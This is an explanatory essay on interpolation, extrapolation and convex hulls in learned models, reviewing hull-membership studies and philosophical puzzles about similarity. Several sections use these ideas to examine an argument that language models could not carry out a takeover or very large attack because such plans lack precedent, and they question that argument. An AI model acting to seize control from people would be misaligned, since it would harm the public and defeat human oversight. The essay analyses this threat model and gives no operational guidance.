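# Interpolation, extrapolation and what counts as unprecedented for a learned model

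## What do interpolation, extrapolation and "unprecedented" mean for a learned model?

A machine learning model interpolates when a new input falls among the examples it learned from, and extrapolates when the input falls beyond them. The terms predate machine learning and were used in the study of time series, where interpolating meant filling a gap between known values and extrapolating meant predicting past the last one. The distinction matters for AI because many people expect a model to be reliable when it interpolates and unreliable when it extrapolates.

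"Unprecedented" is a looser word for a similar idea. A situation or plan is unprecedented for a model if the model's training data contain nothing like it. Training data here means all the examples that shaped the model's behaviour, including any tasks it practised by trial and reward. "Nothing like it" is hard to define because two situations can be alike in one respect and different in another.

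### Inputs as points in a space

A model receives every input as a list of numbers. If each number is treated as a coordinate, the list is a point in a space with one dimension per number, called the input space. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has three numbers per pixel, so it is a point in 3,072 dimensions. A language model cuts text into short pieces called tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers. A passage of a thousand tokens, with a thousand numbers for each, is a point in a million dimensions.

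Data can vary in far fewer ways than they have raw coordinates. If someone photographs a vase on a turntable from every side, each photograph has thousands of coordinates, but the turntable's angle is enough to identify it. The intrinsic dimension of a dataset is the smallest number of coordinates needed to locate a data point within it, so the intrinsic dimension of these photographs is one.

Suppose a model predicts how much heat a building needs from the outdoor temperature alone. It has two training examples, 60 units of heat at 2 degrees and 30 units at 8 degrees. The simplest model is a straight line through them. At 5 degrees the line gives 45 units, which is probably about right. At 11 degrees it gives 15, which is less reliable because the heating may switch off altogether at 10 degrees, and neither example would show this.

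The convex hull makes "between" and "beyond" exact for any number of dimensions. It is the smallest convex region that contains all the training points, where "convex" means that a straight line between two points of the region never leaves it. It is also the set of all weighted averages of the training points. A new input z lies in the hull of the examples x₁, …, xₙ if there are weights w₁, …, wₙ such that

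z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, with every wᵢ ≥ 0 and w₁ + … + wₙ = 1.

The hull of 2 and 8 is the line segment from 2 to 8. The test input 5 is half of 2 plus half of 8, so it lies inside the hull. Reaching 11 would require weights of −½ on 2 and 1½ on 8, but a weighted average allows no negative weights, so 11 lies outside the hull.

If the model also takes wind speed as an input, the data has two dimensions and the hull of three examples is a triangle. Suppose the examples are (0, 0), a cold calm day; (6, 0), a mild calm day; and (0, 6), a cold windy day. The point (2, 2) lies inside the triangle, with a weight of one third on each corner. The point (4, 4) lies outside it, although 4 is within the examples' range for both temperature and wind speed. None of the examples is both fairly mild and fairly windy. An input can therefore fall outside the hull by combining familiar values in a new way, and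 the number of combinations the examples can miss grows with the number of coordinates.

A computer can check whether a point is in the hull even when there are too many dimensions to draw it. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda, 2020) does this with linear programming, which searches for weights that meet the conditions above. If no such weights exist, the point is outside the hull. The check is quick even when listing all the hull's faces would take far too long.

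*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) uses the hull to define both terms. A model interpolates on an input inside the hull or on its boundary, and extrapolates on any other input. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) uses the same definition and notes that it generalises the familiar one-dimensional meaning.

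"Interpolation" has another technical meaning, which often causes confusion. Researchers also say that a model interpolates, or is in the "interpolation regime", when it fits its training data exactly. This meaning concerns the model's fit and has no bearing on where a new input lies. Yousefzadeh and Mollick (2021), in *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models*, point out that a model that fits every training point perfectly still has to extrapolate on inputs outside the convex hull of its training set. A perfect fit also does not make a model useful. An image classifier can reach almost zero error on pictures with random labels and then do no better than guessing on new ones. The argument about precedent does not involve this meaning of "interpolation", so the term is not used that way below.

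### Three senses in which an input can be new

An input may be outside the hull, far from every example, or from a different source. These are three different properties, as the heating model shows, though writers often treat them as one.

The test inputs 5 and 11 are both 3 degrees from the nearest training example, but only 5 is inside the hull. An input of 8.1 is outside the hull but only 0.1 degrees from a training example, so the model will very likely do better on it than on 5. Barbiero and colleagues note that a model may predict better just outside the hull, near known points, than inside it where examples are sparse, though they add that points outside are harder in most practical cases. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, goes further and concludes that membership of the hull does not seem to be the relevant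 criterion.

Some researchers define extrapolation by distance. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) considers all models of a given class that have learned the training distribution perfectly. It defines uncertainty as the worst that any of them could do on a text within a distance δ of some text that distribution can produce. This uncertainty is zero at δ = 0 and grows with δ. In the heating example, many different curves agree on every winter day but differ in spring, and we cannot tell from the winter data which is correct.

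An input is out-of-distribution when it comes from a different source or process than the training data. Suppose the training days came from a winter in which every temperature between 0 and 10 degrees was equally likely. A new day from that winter at 9 degrees is in-distribution, although it lies outside the hull of 2 and 8. If the thermometer then breaks and reads 5 whatever the weather, the reading is in the middle of the hull but out-of-distribution, because a different process produced it, and the model's prediction is worthless.

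| Test input | Convex hull of 2 and 8 | Distance to nearest example | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, on another day of the same winter | inside | 3 | same |
| 9, on another day of the same winter | outside | 1 | same |
| 5, from the broken thermometer | inside | 3 | different |
| 11, on a spring day | outside | 3 | different |

The first and third rows contain the same number, so we can't tell them apart by measuring its position. Whether an input is out-of-distribution depends on how it arose.

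In the spring example, temperatures change but the relation between temperature and heat demand stays the same, which is called covariate shift. With the broken thermometer, the relation itself changes, which is called concept shift. A model that has learned the true relation keeps working under covariate shift but fails under concept shift. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, gives everyday examples of changed distributions, such as a medical model moved to another hospital or a language model that encounters new laws and tools. It warns that the most common mistake is to name the kind of shift without checking that the part assumed to be stable really is.

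Yousefzadeh and Mollick draw the line slightly differently, calling an input out-of-distribution if it has nothing to do with the task the model learned, as when a classifier of everyday objects receives a liver scan and labels it a truck with complete confidence. They also find that this division doesn't match the boundary of the hull, since some regions inside the hull may be irrelevant to the task and some regions outside may be relevant.

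The third sense is hard to apply to language models. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to the lack of a clear natural distribution of language to compare with. Internet-scale training data makes it harder still. To be sure that its test text was out-of-distribution, *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) used a toy model trained only on simple machine-written stories with almost no typing errors, then added errors to the test stories. Nobody has that kind of control with a large commercial model, so a claim that some plan is out-of-distribution for one is a judgement about which resemblances count, and it needs an argument.

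### The argument from lack of precedent

One reason for doubting that language models could bring about a catastrophe runs through these ideas. The catastrophe may be a takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over human institutions against human wishes, or it may be a very large attack that people carry out with AI or that AI carries out itself. Set out as premises, the argument is this:

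1. Learned habits work only near precedent, that is, in situations like those in the training data.
2. A takeover or a very large attack has no precedent in the training data.
3. So a system could not carry one out by habit, and would need counterfactual simulation.
4. Language models do not do counterfactual simulation well enough for this.
5. So language models could not carry out a takeover or a very large attack.

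A shorter version appears in the discussion of *The first AGI will be a buggy mess*, by the blogger titotal. There, titotal accepts that "an AI's ability to achieve its goals will not generalise well out of distribution" is a fair summary.

A learned habit is a response that comes straight from training, with no estimate of what the alternatives would lead to. In counterfactual simulation, the system considers actions it has not taken, estimates what each would lead to, and chooses among them. Neuroscience has a similar contrast, and *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) illustrates the weakness of habit with an animal or machine that keeps trying a familiar path to its goal after the path has been blocked. A planner with a model of the maze would recognize that the path no longer leads to the goal and look for another.

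The first premise has wide support in some form. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) calls the belief that deep learning is good at interpolation and poor at extrapolation a prevailing "folk-theory". *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026), which is about using language models to generate scientific data, says that models should fail catastrophically on tasks that need combinations of parameters outside the convex hull of the training examples, and that further training only enlarges the hull. This hull is defined by experimental parameters, so somebody has already decided that those quantities matter and the wording of the request does not. That is a natural choice for a circuit test, but a political or military plan has no ready-made list of parameters.

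Language models can simulate counterfactuals, at least in simple settings. In *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025), a game-playing agent gives a language model the current state of the game, a possible move and the rules it has worked out so far, and the model describes in words the state and reward that would follow. The agent can repeat this for each move and compare the results before it acts. This approach is weakest at staying accurate over many steps. Song and Cai (2026) observe that when an agent imagines something false about its surroundings, the error can persist in its model of the world and distort later decisions.

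Habit and simulation may also be less separate than the third premise suggests. *General agents need world models* proves that any agent able to generalise to multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that this model can be recovered from the agent's behaviour. This does not refute the premise, because the agent doesn't have to use that model each time it acts. But it does mean that good performance across many long tasks is evidence that an agent has learned more than a set of fixed responses.

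The argument depends first on the second premise. If a takeover does have a precedent, the first premise gives no reason to think that habit would fail, so the need for simulation does not follow. The second premise is also incomplete, because it does not specify the level of description, which is how much detail to keep when comparing the plan with the training data.

Whether a takeover counts as unprecedented depends on how generally it is described. Described down to each message and command, it is certainly new, but so is a reply to a customer's complaint that no one has written word for word before, and models write such replies without trouble. Described as gathering resources and allies while hiding one's aims until it is too late for anyone to resist, a takeover resembles many past coups and conquests. Descriptions in terms of component skills fall between these two levels. In *The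 bullseye framework*, titotal argued that an AI would be especially flawed at things it was not meant to do, such as conquering the planet. A reply objected that developers may well train it in many of the abilities required, including strategic planning and getting people to do what it wants.

The choice of level also affects the first premise, and the argument works only if both premises are true at the same level: learned habits must fail where precedent ends, and a takeover or a very large attack must be without precedent. At the level of raw inputs, the second premise is true but the first is false. Balestriero and colleagues show that in high-dimensional spaces almost every new input lies outside the hull, and models handle a great many such inputs well. At the most general level, the first premise is easier to believe, but the second looks false. So the question is at what level of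 description learned habits carry over from one situation to another, and whether these plans are still new at that level.

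## Is almost every new input in a high-dimensional space an extrapolation?

Almost every new photograph or passage of text, taken as raw numbers, is an extrapolation in the sense that it lies outside the convex hull of the examples a model has learned from. Balestriero and colleagues argued this in October 2021, disputing the common beliefs that modern neural networks work well because they interpolate correctly and that new inputs usually fall inside the hull. They concluded that existing models extrapolate nearly all the time, and that this doesn't indicate that a model will fail.

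Critics accept the geometry but argue that interpolation should not be judged in the space of raw inputs. The paper also misstates its main theorem, and the correct version strengthens the case against the convex hull.

### Why the hull misses most new inputs

Suppose the training examples fill the middle 90% of the range of every coordinate, and new inputs are spread evenly over the whole range. With one coordinate, 90% of new inputs fall among the examples. With two coordinates, the share is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, because an input must fall within the middle 90% on both. With 100 coordinates, it is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. Even this overestimates the share inside the convex hull of the examples, which reaches into the corners of that box only if some examples lie there.

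*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* gave a geometric argument in 2020 that a model may have to extrapolate even when new inputs come from the same source as its training data. Most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies close to its boundary, so new points tend to land at or beyond the edge of what the training examples cover.

The hull is even less useful when there are fewer examples than dimensions. Two points span a line, three span a plane, and n points span at most n − 1 dimensions. The hull is then flat, like a sheet of paper in a room, and a new point almost never lands exactly on the sheet. Barbiero and colleagues, who proposed the hull as a way to assess generalization, concede that computing it is "ultimately useless" in this case. The standard image collections are large enough to avoid this problem. CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs,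 has 50,000 training pictures in 3,072 dimensions. Its hull has volume, but new pictures still fall outside it.

### Which dimension counts

Balestriero and colleagues used three kinds of artificial data to test whether the low intrinsic dimension of photographs could keep new ones inside the hull. For each setting, they drew a training set and a new point from the same source, checked whether the point fell inside the hull, and repeated this 500,000 times.

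Balestriero and colleagues first tested data from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution that filled every dimension of its space. For a new point to have an even chance of falling inside the convex hull of the examples, they needed about 10 examples in two dimensions and about 250 in seven.

The second kind lay along a curve that wound through the same spaces, so its intrinsic dimension was one. The number of examples needed still grew exponentially with the dimension of the surrounding space.

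The third kind was a four-dimensional cloud placed in a flat slice of a larger space, and the extra dimensions made no difference. The dimension that matters is therefore that of the smallest flat space containing all the data. This can be high even for a curve, whose intrinsic dimension is one.

Photographs of a vase on a turntable trace a curve as the vase rotates, and a new photograph on that curve can lie outside the convex hull of the training photographs. Suppose the training data contain photographs at 10 and 20 degrees, and the new photograph is at 15 degrees. It is halfway between them by angle. But a weighted average of the two training photographs is a double exposure with two faint vases, so it does not match a clean photograph of one vase.

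The same is true of points on a circle. A straight line between any two of them passes through the circle's interior, so no point on the circle is a weighted average of other points on it. However many examples from the circle one adds, a new point on it stays outside their convex hull and still counts as extrapolation by the hull test, even as the nearest example gets closer.

### Real pictures and learned features

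Balestriero and colleagues then turned to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to CIFAR-10, and to ImageNet, which has about a million larger photographs. They reduced the pictures either by keeping only a central patch, which they widened step by step, or by blurring and shrinking the whole picture. With both methods, the share of test pictures inside the hull fell exponentially as the number of dimensions rose, and it was negligible well before the pictures reached full size. The largest versions had 147 numbers, which is 19% of an MNIST picture, 5% of a CIFAR-10 picture and less than 1% of an ImageNet picture.

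A trained network bases its decisions on features, a shorter list of numbers it computes from the pixels. Pictures of the same kind end up with similar features, so interpolation might happen there even if it doesn't happen among the pixels. To test this, Balestriero and colleagues used ResNet18, a standard image network that gives 512 features per picture, already trained on ImageNet. They picked 10, 20 or 30 features at random and measured how many test pictures fell inside the hull of the training pictures. For comparison, they did the same with a random projection, which mixes the pixels into 512 numbers without any learning.

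| Test pictures | How the 512 numbers arise | Inside hull, 10 dimensions | 20 dimensions | 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | random projection | 83% | 12% | 0% |
| MNIST | trained network | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR-10 | random projection | 89% | 41% | 15% |
| CIFAR-10 | trained network | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | random projection | 81% | 48% | 22% |
| ImageNet | trained network | 90% | 26% | 1% |

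For ImageNet, the share of images inside the hull of the trained features falls from 90% to 26% to 1%. These figures are upper limits for all 512 features, because leaving out coordinates can move a point into the hull but never out of it. Training does not consistently bring more images inside the hull. At 30 dimensions, the hull of the trained features contains fewer photographs than the hull of the random projection. It contains more MNIST digits, although that figure has a wide margin of error.

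Researchers often flatten high-dimensional data into a two-dimensional map, which can make extrapolation look like interpolation because new points seem to sit among old ones. Balestriero and colleagues tried eight common mapping methods on the corners of high-dimensional cubes, where every point lies outside the hull of all the others. All eight methods lost this information and made the data look much more like interpolation than it was.

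### How many examples would interpolation take?

As printed, the paper's main theorem gives a threshold of 2^(d/2)/d examples for points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that a new point falls inside the examples' convex hull tends to 1 if there are more examples than the threshold, and to 0 if there are fewer. For d = 100, the threshold is about 10¹³.

Balestriero and colleagues credit this theorem to a 1988 paper by Bárány and Füredi, but the 1988 result gives the probability of a different event, that all N points are in convex position, meaning that none lies in the hull of the others. The threshold for N is near 2^(d/2), or about 10¹⁵ for d = 100. Below it, every point is probably a corner of the hull, and above it, at least one point probably lies inside. But one point may lie inside while nearly all the others, and nearly all new points, do not.

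The number of examples needed to enclose a typical new point follows from the geometry of a ball of radius 1.

In d dimensions, a ball of radius r with the same center as the unit ball holds a share r^d of the unit ball's volume. For d = 100, a ball of radius 0.99 holds only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so most points drawn uniformly from the unit ball lie within 0.01 of its surface. In general, a typical new point lies about 1/d from the surface.

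A flat plane through the new point, at right angles to the line from the centre, slices a thin cap off the ball. If no training example lies in the cap, all the examples are on the other side of the plane. Every weighted average of them is there too, so the new point is outside the hull.

By Pythagoras, the flat base of the cap has radius √(1 − r²). With r = 1 − 1/d this is about √(2/d), which is 0.14 for d = 100. The whole cap fits inside a ball of that radius, so its share of the volume is at most (2/d)^(d/2). A random example lands in the cap with at most this probability, so it takes at least (d/2)^(d/2) examples on average to get one there. For d = 100 this is 50⁵⁰, or about 10⁸⁵.

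This argument gives only a minimum, since an example in the cap does not guarantee that the hull contains the new point. *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes* (Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi, 2019) proves that the estimate is still about right. If the number of examples grows as (d/2x)^(d/2) for some fixed x, the share of the ball inside the hull tends to e^(−x). Setting x = 1 gives the number derived above, and a new point then has about a 37% chance of falling inside. By the same formula, even a 1% chance in 100 dimensions requires more than 10⁵⁰ examples.

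The same geometry roughly recovers the 1988 threshold. The hull of N examples extends to about the radius at which a cap holds 1/N of the volume. For N = 2^(d/2), that radius is √½ (about 0.71), and a ball of that radius also holds 1/N of the volume. Each point therefore has roughly a 1 in N chance of lying inside the hull of the others, so we should expect about one of the N points to do so.

| Number of examples | Formula | For d = 100 |
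|---|---|---|
| Threshold printed in the 2021 paper | 2^(d/2)/d | about 10¹³ |
| Some example probably lies in the hull of the others | 2^(d/2) | about 10¹⁵ |
| A new point has a fair chance of lying in the hull | (d/2)^(d/2) | about 10⁸⁵ |

With a dataset of 10¹⁵ examples in 100 dimensions, a new input would have around a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance of falling inside the hull, whereas the printed theorem implies that nearly every new input would. The number of examples needed grows faster than exponentially, so the mistake makes the paper's case look weaker than it is. The printed formula also fits the paper's own simulations badly. In seven dimensions it gives fewer than two examples, while the simulation gives about 250. However, that simulation used a Gaussian cloud, and a theorem about limits need not hold at such a low dimension.

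The number of examples needed also depends heavily on the shape of the data. *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes* (2020) contrasts the ball with the cube, for which exponentially many examples are enough. Dyer, Füredi and McDiarmid, in *Volumes Spanned by Random Points in the Hypercube*, showed that if the examples are random corners of a cube, about 1.213^d of them enclose most of its volume. For d = 100 that is only about 250 million, which real datasets can reach. For the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 picture it is more than 10²⁵⁷. Photographs fill neither a ball nor a cube, so none of these formulas predicts the share of photographs inside the hull, and we have to rely on measurements like those in the first table.

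The size of these numbers also rules out the common shortcut of reducing the number of dimensions with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. The lemma guarantees that N points can be mapped into fewer dimensions while all the distances between them stay nearly the same, but the number of dimensions it requires grows with the logarithm of N. If N is large enough for interpolation, its logarithm is at least proportional to d, and Balestriero and colleagues point out that the lemma then requires more dimensions than the data had to begin with.

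### Interpolation along a curved surface

Bonnasse-Gahot replied in 2022 that the convex hull had been defined in the wrong space. The reply begins with two artificial neurons that respond to a single quantity, such as the angle of a line. Each responds most strongly at its own preferred value and less strongly on either side.

For example, suppose the quantity runs from 0 to 1, one neuron prefers 0 and the other prefers 1, and each neuron's response at a distance t from its preferred value is e^(−t²). The training examples are 0, which produces the responses (1, 0.37), and 1, which produces (0.37, 1). A test input of 0.5 is halfway between them and produces (0.78, 0.78), but the point halfway between the two training responses is (0.68, 0.68). The test input is inside the hull on the original scale and outside it in the space of neural responses, because the responses follow an arc while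 the hull is the straight line between the arc's ends.

In a real network nobody knows the original scale in advance, so Bonnasse-Gahot used an autoencoder to look for it. An autoencoder is a network that squeezes its input through a narrow bottleneck and then tries to rebuild it on the other side. The experiment went as follows:

1. Train a network to classify MNIST digits or CIFAR-10 photographs, then freeze it. Its last hidden layer has 128 neurons.
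2. Train an autoencoder to rebuild the 128 responses from only 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers.
3. Give the rebuilt responses to the rest of the frozen network and measure its accuracy.
4. Find the smallest bottleneck at which the network is as accurate as before. Its width is an estimate of the intrinsic dimension of the responses.
5. Check how many test pictures lie inside the hull of the training pictures in the bottleneck's coordinates.

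On artificial data whose dimension was known, the method found the right number. On the real pictures, 8 dimensions were enough and sometimes 4, and the more accurate networks needed fewer. Almost all test pictures fell inside the hull with 2, 4 or 8 dimensions, and about half did with 16. By Balestriero and colleagues' own definition, then, these networks were interpolating. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* similarly holds that much of what the hull definition labels extrapolation can also be understood as interpolation along the curved surface, or manifold, on which the data lie.

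The two sides disagree mainly about which coordinates describe what the network is doing, and very little about measurements. Balestriero and colleagues also found about 90% of test pictures inside the hull when using only 10 features. With tens of thousands of examples and fewer than ten dimensions, most new points from the same source will be inside the hull in almost any coordinates. But those 10 features, out of 512, hold only a small part of the network's information about a picture, whereas Bonnasse-Gahot's 8 numbers contain everything the network needs to choose a label.

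An earlier paper, *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (Yousefzadeh, 2021), considered the idea of a hidden low-dimensional surface and found "no trace" of it. Its evidence was that all CIFAR-10 test pictures lay outside the hull even in the 64 features that a trained network computes just before it assigns a label. But the two-neuron example shows that points on a curved surface can lie outside the hull in the features and inside it along the surface, so Yousefzadeh's test could not have detected such a surface.

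The low dimension Bonnasse-Gahot found may reflect the simplicity of the task as much as the nature of photographs, because the bottleneck has to preserve only what the network needs to sort pictures into ten classes. A system that has to describe a scene or plan what to do in it would presumably need to keep more. Another autoencoder could also give the same surface different coordinates, and some points near the edge would then switch between interpolation and extrapolation.

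### Distance from the training data

Bonnasse-Gahot then tested whether being inside the hull matters at all, using the 16-dimensional case because it had many test pictures both inside and outside the hull. A statistical model predicted whether the network would classify each picture correctly, based on whether the picture was inside the hull and how far it was from the nearest training example. Distance was the main predictor. The network was more likely to misclassify pictures far from any training example, even when they were inside the hull, and it was likely to correctly classify pictures that were just outside the hull but close to an example. Being inside the hull had no reliable effect across networks and datasets. One group of networks didn't fit the pattern for some measures of distance, but those networks performed poorly in general.

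This pattern fits what François Chollet, who created the Keras neural-network software, calls local generalization, in which a model can handle inputs close to its training examples and gets worse as the distance grows, with no sudden drop at the edge of the hull. Bonnasse-Gahot found that the link between distance and error was strongest in the best networks. These networks seem to represent pictures in a way that places new ones close to old ones, rather than being better at extrapolating, which might have made the link weaker.

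Yousefzadeh measured distance from the hull itself. For a test picture z and training pictures x₁, …, xₙ, the method keeps to the conditions that define the hull and looks for the weights that minimise

‖z − (w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ)‖².

The resulting weighted average is the point of the hull closest to z. Every CIFAR-10 test picture lay outside the hull. Yousefzadeh and Mollick report that the test pictures' distances from the hull ranged from 1% to 27% of its diameter, which is the largest distance between any two of its points, and averaged 10%. In pixel units, the diameter is 13,621, so the average distance from the hull is roughly 1,360. That is a little over a quarter of the average distance between two training pictures, which is 4,838. When Yousefzadeh shuffled the pixels of all the pictures, the test pictures were still outside the hull but much further away.

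These distances are moderate but not negligible. Yousefzadeh and Mollick replaced each test picture with the nearest point of the hull and gave the results to a trained network. Its accuracy fell from above 90% to 33%, even though it was now, by definition, interpolating instead of extrapolating. Being inside the hull is therefore not enough to make an input easy for a model. Moving the pictures to the hull had blurred away the details that identified the object, and most of the new pictures would be hard for a person to recognise too.

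Yousefzadeh and Mollick also compared the photographs with a table of data from FICO, a credit-scoring company. About half of the FICO test points were inside the hull, and those outside were only 1.5% of the diameter away on average. Deep networks do no better than simple models on the FICO data, but they have a clear advantage on photographs. Yousefzadeh and Mollick suggest that deep networks are most useful where a task demands more extrapolation. Two datasets are weak evidence, since photographs differ from credit records in many other ways.

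Any measure of distance depends on the coordinates, just as the hull does. In pixel space, the CIFAR-10 test pictures furthest from the hull are mostly very white or very black. Yousefzadeh notes that a picture of a cat can move a long way in pixel space when only the background or the cat's colour changes. When distance is measured in the features of a trained network, the furthest pictures show something unlike the training pictures, which is closer to what people mean by "new".

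The same difficulty arises for language models. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models*, from 2026, starts from the observation that in practice a model almost never receives a prompt it saw in training, so nearly all its use is extrapolation of some kind. The paper's measure of uncertainty can be written as

U(δ) = sup TV( P(· | x′), Q(· | x′) ).

Here x′ is any text within distance δ of the training texts, and P and Q are any two models of the same class that make identical predictions on all the training texts. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two models assign to any set of possible next tokens. It is 0 if their predictions are identical and 1 if no token has a positive probability under both models. "Sup" means the largest value over all such texts and pairs of models. If U(δ) is small, the training texts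 largely determine what a model of this class that fits them will predict for any text within distance δ of them.

One distance the paper suggests is the Hamming distance, which counts the positions where two texts have different tokens. If each word is one token, "do not open the valve" and "do now open the valve" are at distance 1, although they call for opposite actions. A polite rewording of the first sentence could be at distance 5 from it and call for the same action.

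The paper proposes training the model on randomly altered versions of each text, for example with synonyms inserted, and altering prompts in the same way when the model is in use. One of its theorems gives a condition under which U(δ) is then zero at every distance. Suppose we divide all possible texts into groups and alter every text in a group in the same way, so that the model cannot tell them apart. One training text from each group is then enough, because the model treats any new text like one it was trained on. But U(δ) measures whether models agree, and they can agree on a wrong answer. If the two sentences about the valve were in the same group, every model would treat them alike. The result therefore depends on a good grouping, which the theorem does not supply. The experiments used language models with at most 1.3 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards.

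### Consequences for the argument from precedent

A novelty test helps to predict failure only if it separates the inputs a model handles well from those it handles badly. The hull test does not do this for raw inputs in many dimensions. Every CIFAR-10 test photograph is outside the hull, yet a good network labels more than 90% of them correctly. The liver scan that a network confidently labelled a truck is also outside the hull. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025), a review of models that predict the behaviour of atoms, likewise notes that the hull test classifies most points in high dimensions as out-of-distribution. So if a plan for a takeover lies outside the hull of all the text a language model was trained on, that is no evidence that the model would fail at it.

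The hull can still be informative when a few well-chosen quantities describe each case, as in the FICO data and perhaps in the laboratory experiments of *The Novelty Horizon H_N*. Language models extrapolate in the raw-input sense on almost every prompt, so that paper's claim that the usual kind cannot extrapolate at all is false in this sense. Testing whether the claim holds for a given set of parameters requires experiments.

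Routine extrapolation of this kind also does not show that a model could manage a takeover. The test pictures in these studies came from the same collections as the training pictures and showed the same kinds of object. They were not far outside the hull, so success on them is weak evidence about inputs that are much further away or come from a different source. The measurements come from image classifiers that are small by today's standards and give one label per picture. None involved a language model, or a plan in which each step depends on the one before. Bonnasse-Gahot's finding that errors increase with distance supports a version of the first premise, that learned habits work only near precedent, if "near" is measured in the coordinates a model has learned to use.

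Whether a case counts as new can depend on the coordinates used to describe it. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* recounts an experiment by the psychologist Gary Marcus in which a model trained on even numbers handled nearby even numbers it had not seen but failed on odd ones. On the number line, 7 lies between 6 and 8, so it is inside the convex hull of the even numbers. In binary, with one coordinate for each digit, every even number ends in 0 and 7 ends in 1. No weighted average of zeros gives a 1, so 7 is outside the hull.

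## At what level of description does a situation count as new?

The deputy chair of a rowing club wants to become chair. The deputy schedules the annual meeting for a holiday weekend, when most opponents will be away, and wins the vote. We can describe this at five levels of detail.

| Level | Description | In a language model's training data? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The exact wording of every email, notice and speech | almost certainly not |
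| 2 | A rowing club's deputy chair becomes chair by holding the vote on a holiday weekend | probably not |
| 3 | An official wins a higher office by timing the vote so that opponents miss it | yes |
| 4 | Someone wins an office by controlling the procedure | yes, often |
| 5 | An actor gains power | yes, in countless forms |

Each row drops some detail from the one before and adds nothing. Write φₖ(x) for the description of a situation x at level k, where a higher k means less detail. Then φₖ(x) determines φₖ₊₁(x). A situation x is precedented at level k if the training data contain a situation x′ with φₖ(x′) = φₖ(x).

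A situation that has a precedent at one level also has one at every coarser level. If two situations have the same description at level 3, dropping the same details from both leaves them with the same description at level 4. So each situation has a finest level at which it has a precedent, which for the rowing club is probably level 3.

Calling a plan unprecedented is almost uninformative unless we state the level, because nearly everything is new at level 1 and no seizure of power is new at level 5.

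We can also choose which details to drop. If we keep the club and the weekend but leave out the vote, we get "a rowing club holds an event on a holiday weekend". That has plenty of precedent too, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to become chair, so we need a reason to prefer some descriptions to others.

### Resemblance does not pick out a level

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that we cannot settle the matter by looking for the past situations that most resemble the new one. In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), he grants that "the future will be in some way like the past", but only because anything that happens will resemble the past in some way. Wherever the next measurement in a series falls, some curve passes through it and all the earlier ones, as in the heating example.

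Actions have the same ambiguity. Someone who has just swatted a fly and is told to "do that again" may reasonably ask whether to swat another fly or repeat the movement. Two performances of a symphony can sound very different and still be performances of the same work, because both follow the score.

Counting shared properties can't show which things are more alike if every possible group of things counts as a property. Two swans and a duckling can form seven groups: three with one bird, three with two, and one with all three. The two swans belong together in two of these groups, the pair of swans and the group of all three. The duckling and either swan also belong together in two. Goodman notes that in a world of n things, any two share 2ⁿ⁻² properties.

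The physicist Satosi Watanabe had proved a version of this in the 1960s and named it the theorem of the ugly duckling. Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, sets out the proof in terms of predicates, which are descriptions such as "lands on an even number". A die can land in six ways, and there is one predicate for each set of outcomes, so there are 2⁶ = 64. A roll of 2 satisfies 32 of them. A roll of 2 and a roll of 4 share 16, and each satisfies another 16 that the other does not. Dividing the shared predicates by all those that either roll satisfies gives a degree of resemblance of

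16 / (16 + 16 + 16) = 1/3.

If every possible description counts equally, a die roll of 2 is no more like a roll of 4 than it is like a roll of 5. The first two rolls share the description "even", but 2 and 5 share the description "2 or 5", which counts just as much. On the same assumption, a new plan for a coup is no more like past coups than it is like a recipe for bread.

Blumson shows that the problem is hard to fix by refusing to count "2 or 5" as a real property. If we throw out only the predicates that nothing satisfies, the answer is still 1/3. If we keep only the most specific ones, such as "lands two", each thing has exactly one property and shares it with nothing else, so the resemblance between any two different things is zero. David Armstrong's theory of properties falls between these extremes, since it allows properties joined by "and" but none formed with "or" or "not". Blumson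 argues that under this theory, too, each thing has at most one property.

Blumson's solution is to keep counting shared properties but weight them by how natural or important they are. Goodman had considered importance and found it too unstable, "varying with every shift of context and interest". At an airport check-in, for example, an onlooker may compare bags by shape and colour, the pilot by weight, and the passengers by owner and destination.

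This instability is less damaging than Goodman made it sound. Psychologists have built useful measures of similarity in which the weights change with the context, and once we know the pilot's purpose, we can tell which bags are alike. But it does mean we have to state the purpose before we ask whether something is new.

### Green, grue and the end of the training data

In Goodman's most famous example, something is "grue" if it is green and someone observes it before a future date t, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so past emeralds support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two rules give different predictions about emeralds that people first see after t. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) describes the lesson as a need to separate the predicates that we can project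 onto new cases from those we cannot.

For a language model, a natural choice of t is the date its training data end. Any rule the data support has a grue-like rival that agrees with it up to that date and differs afterwards. No amount of training data excludes all such rivals, so every learner must favour some descriptions over others before it can learn anything.

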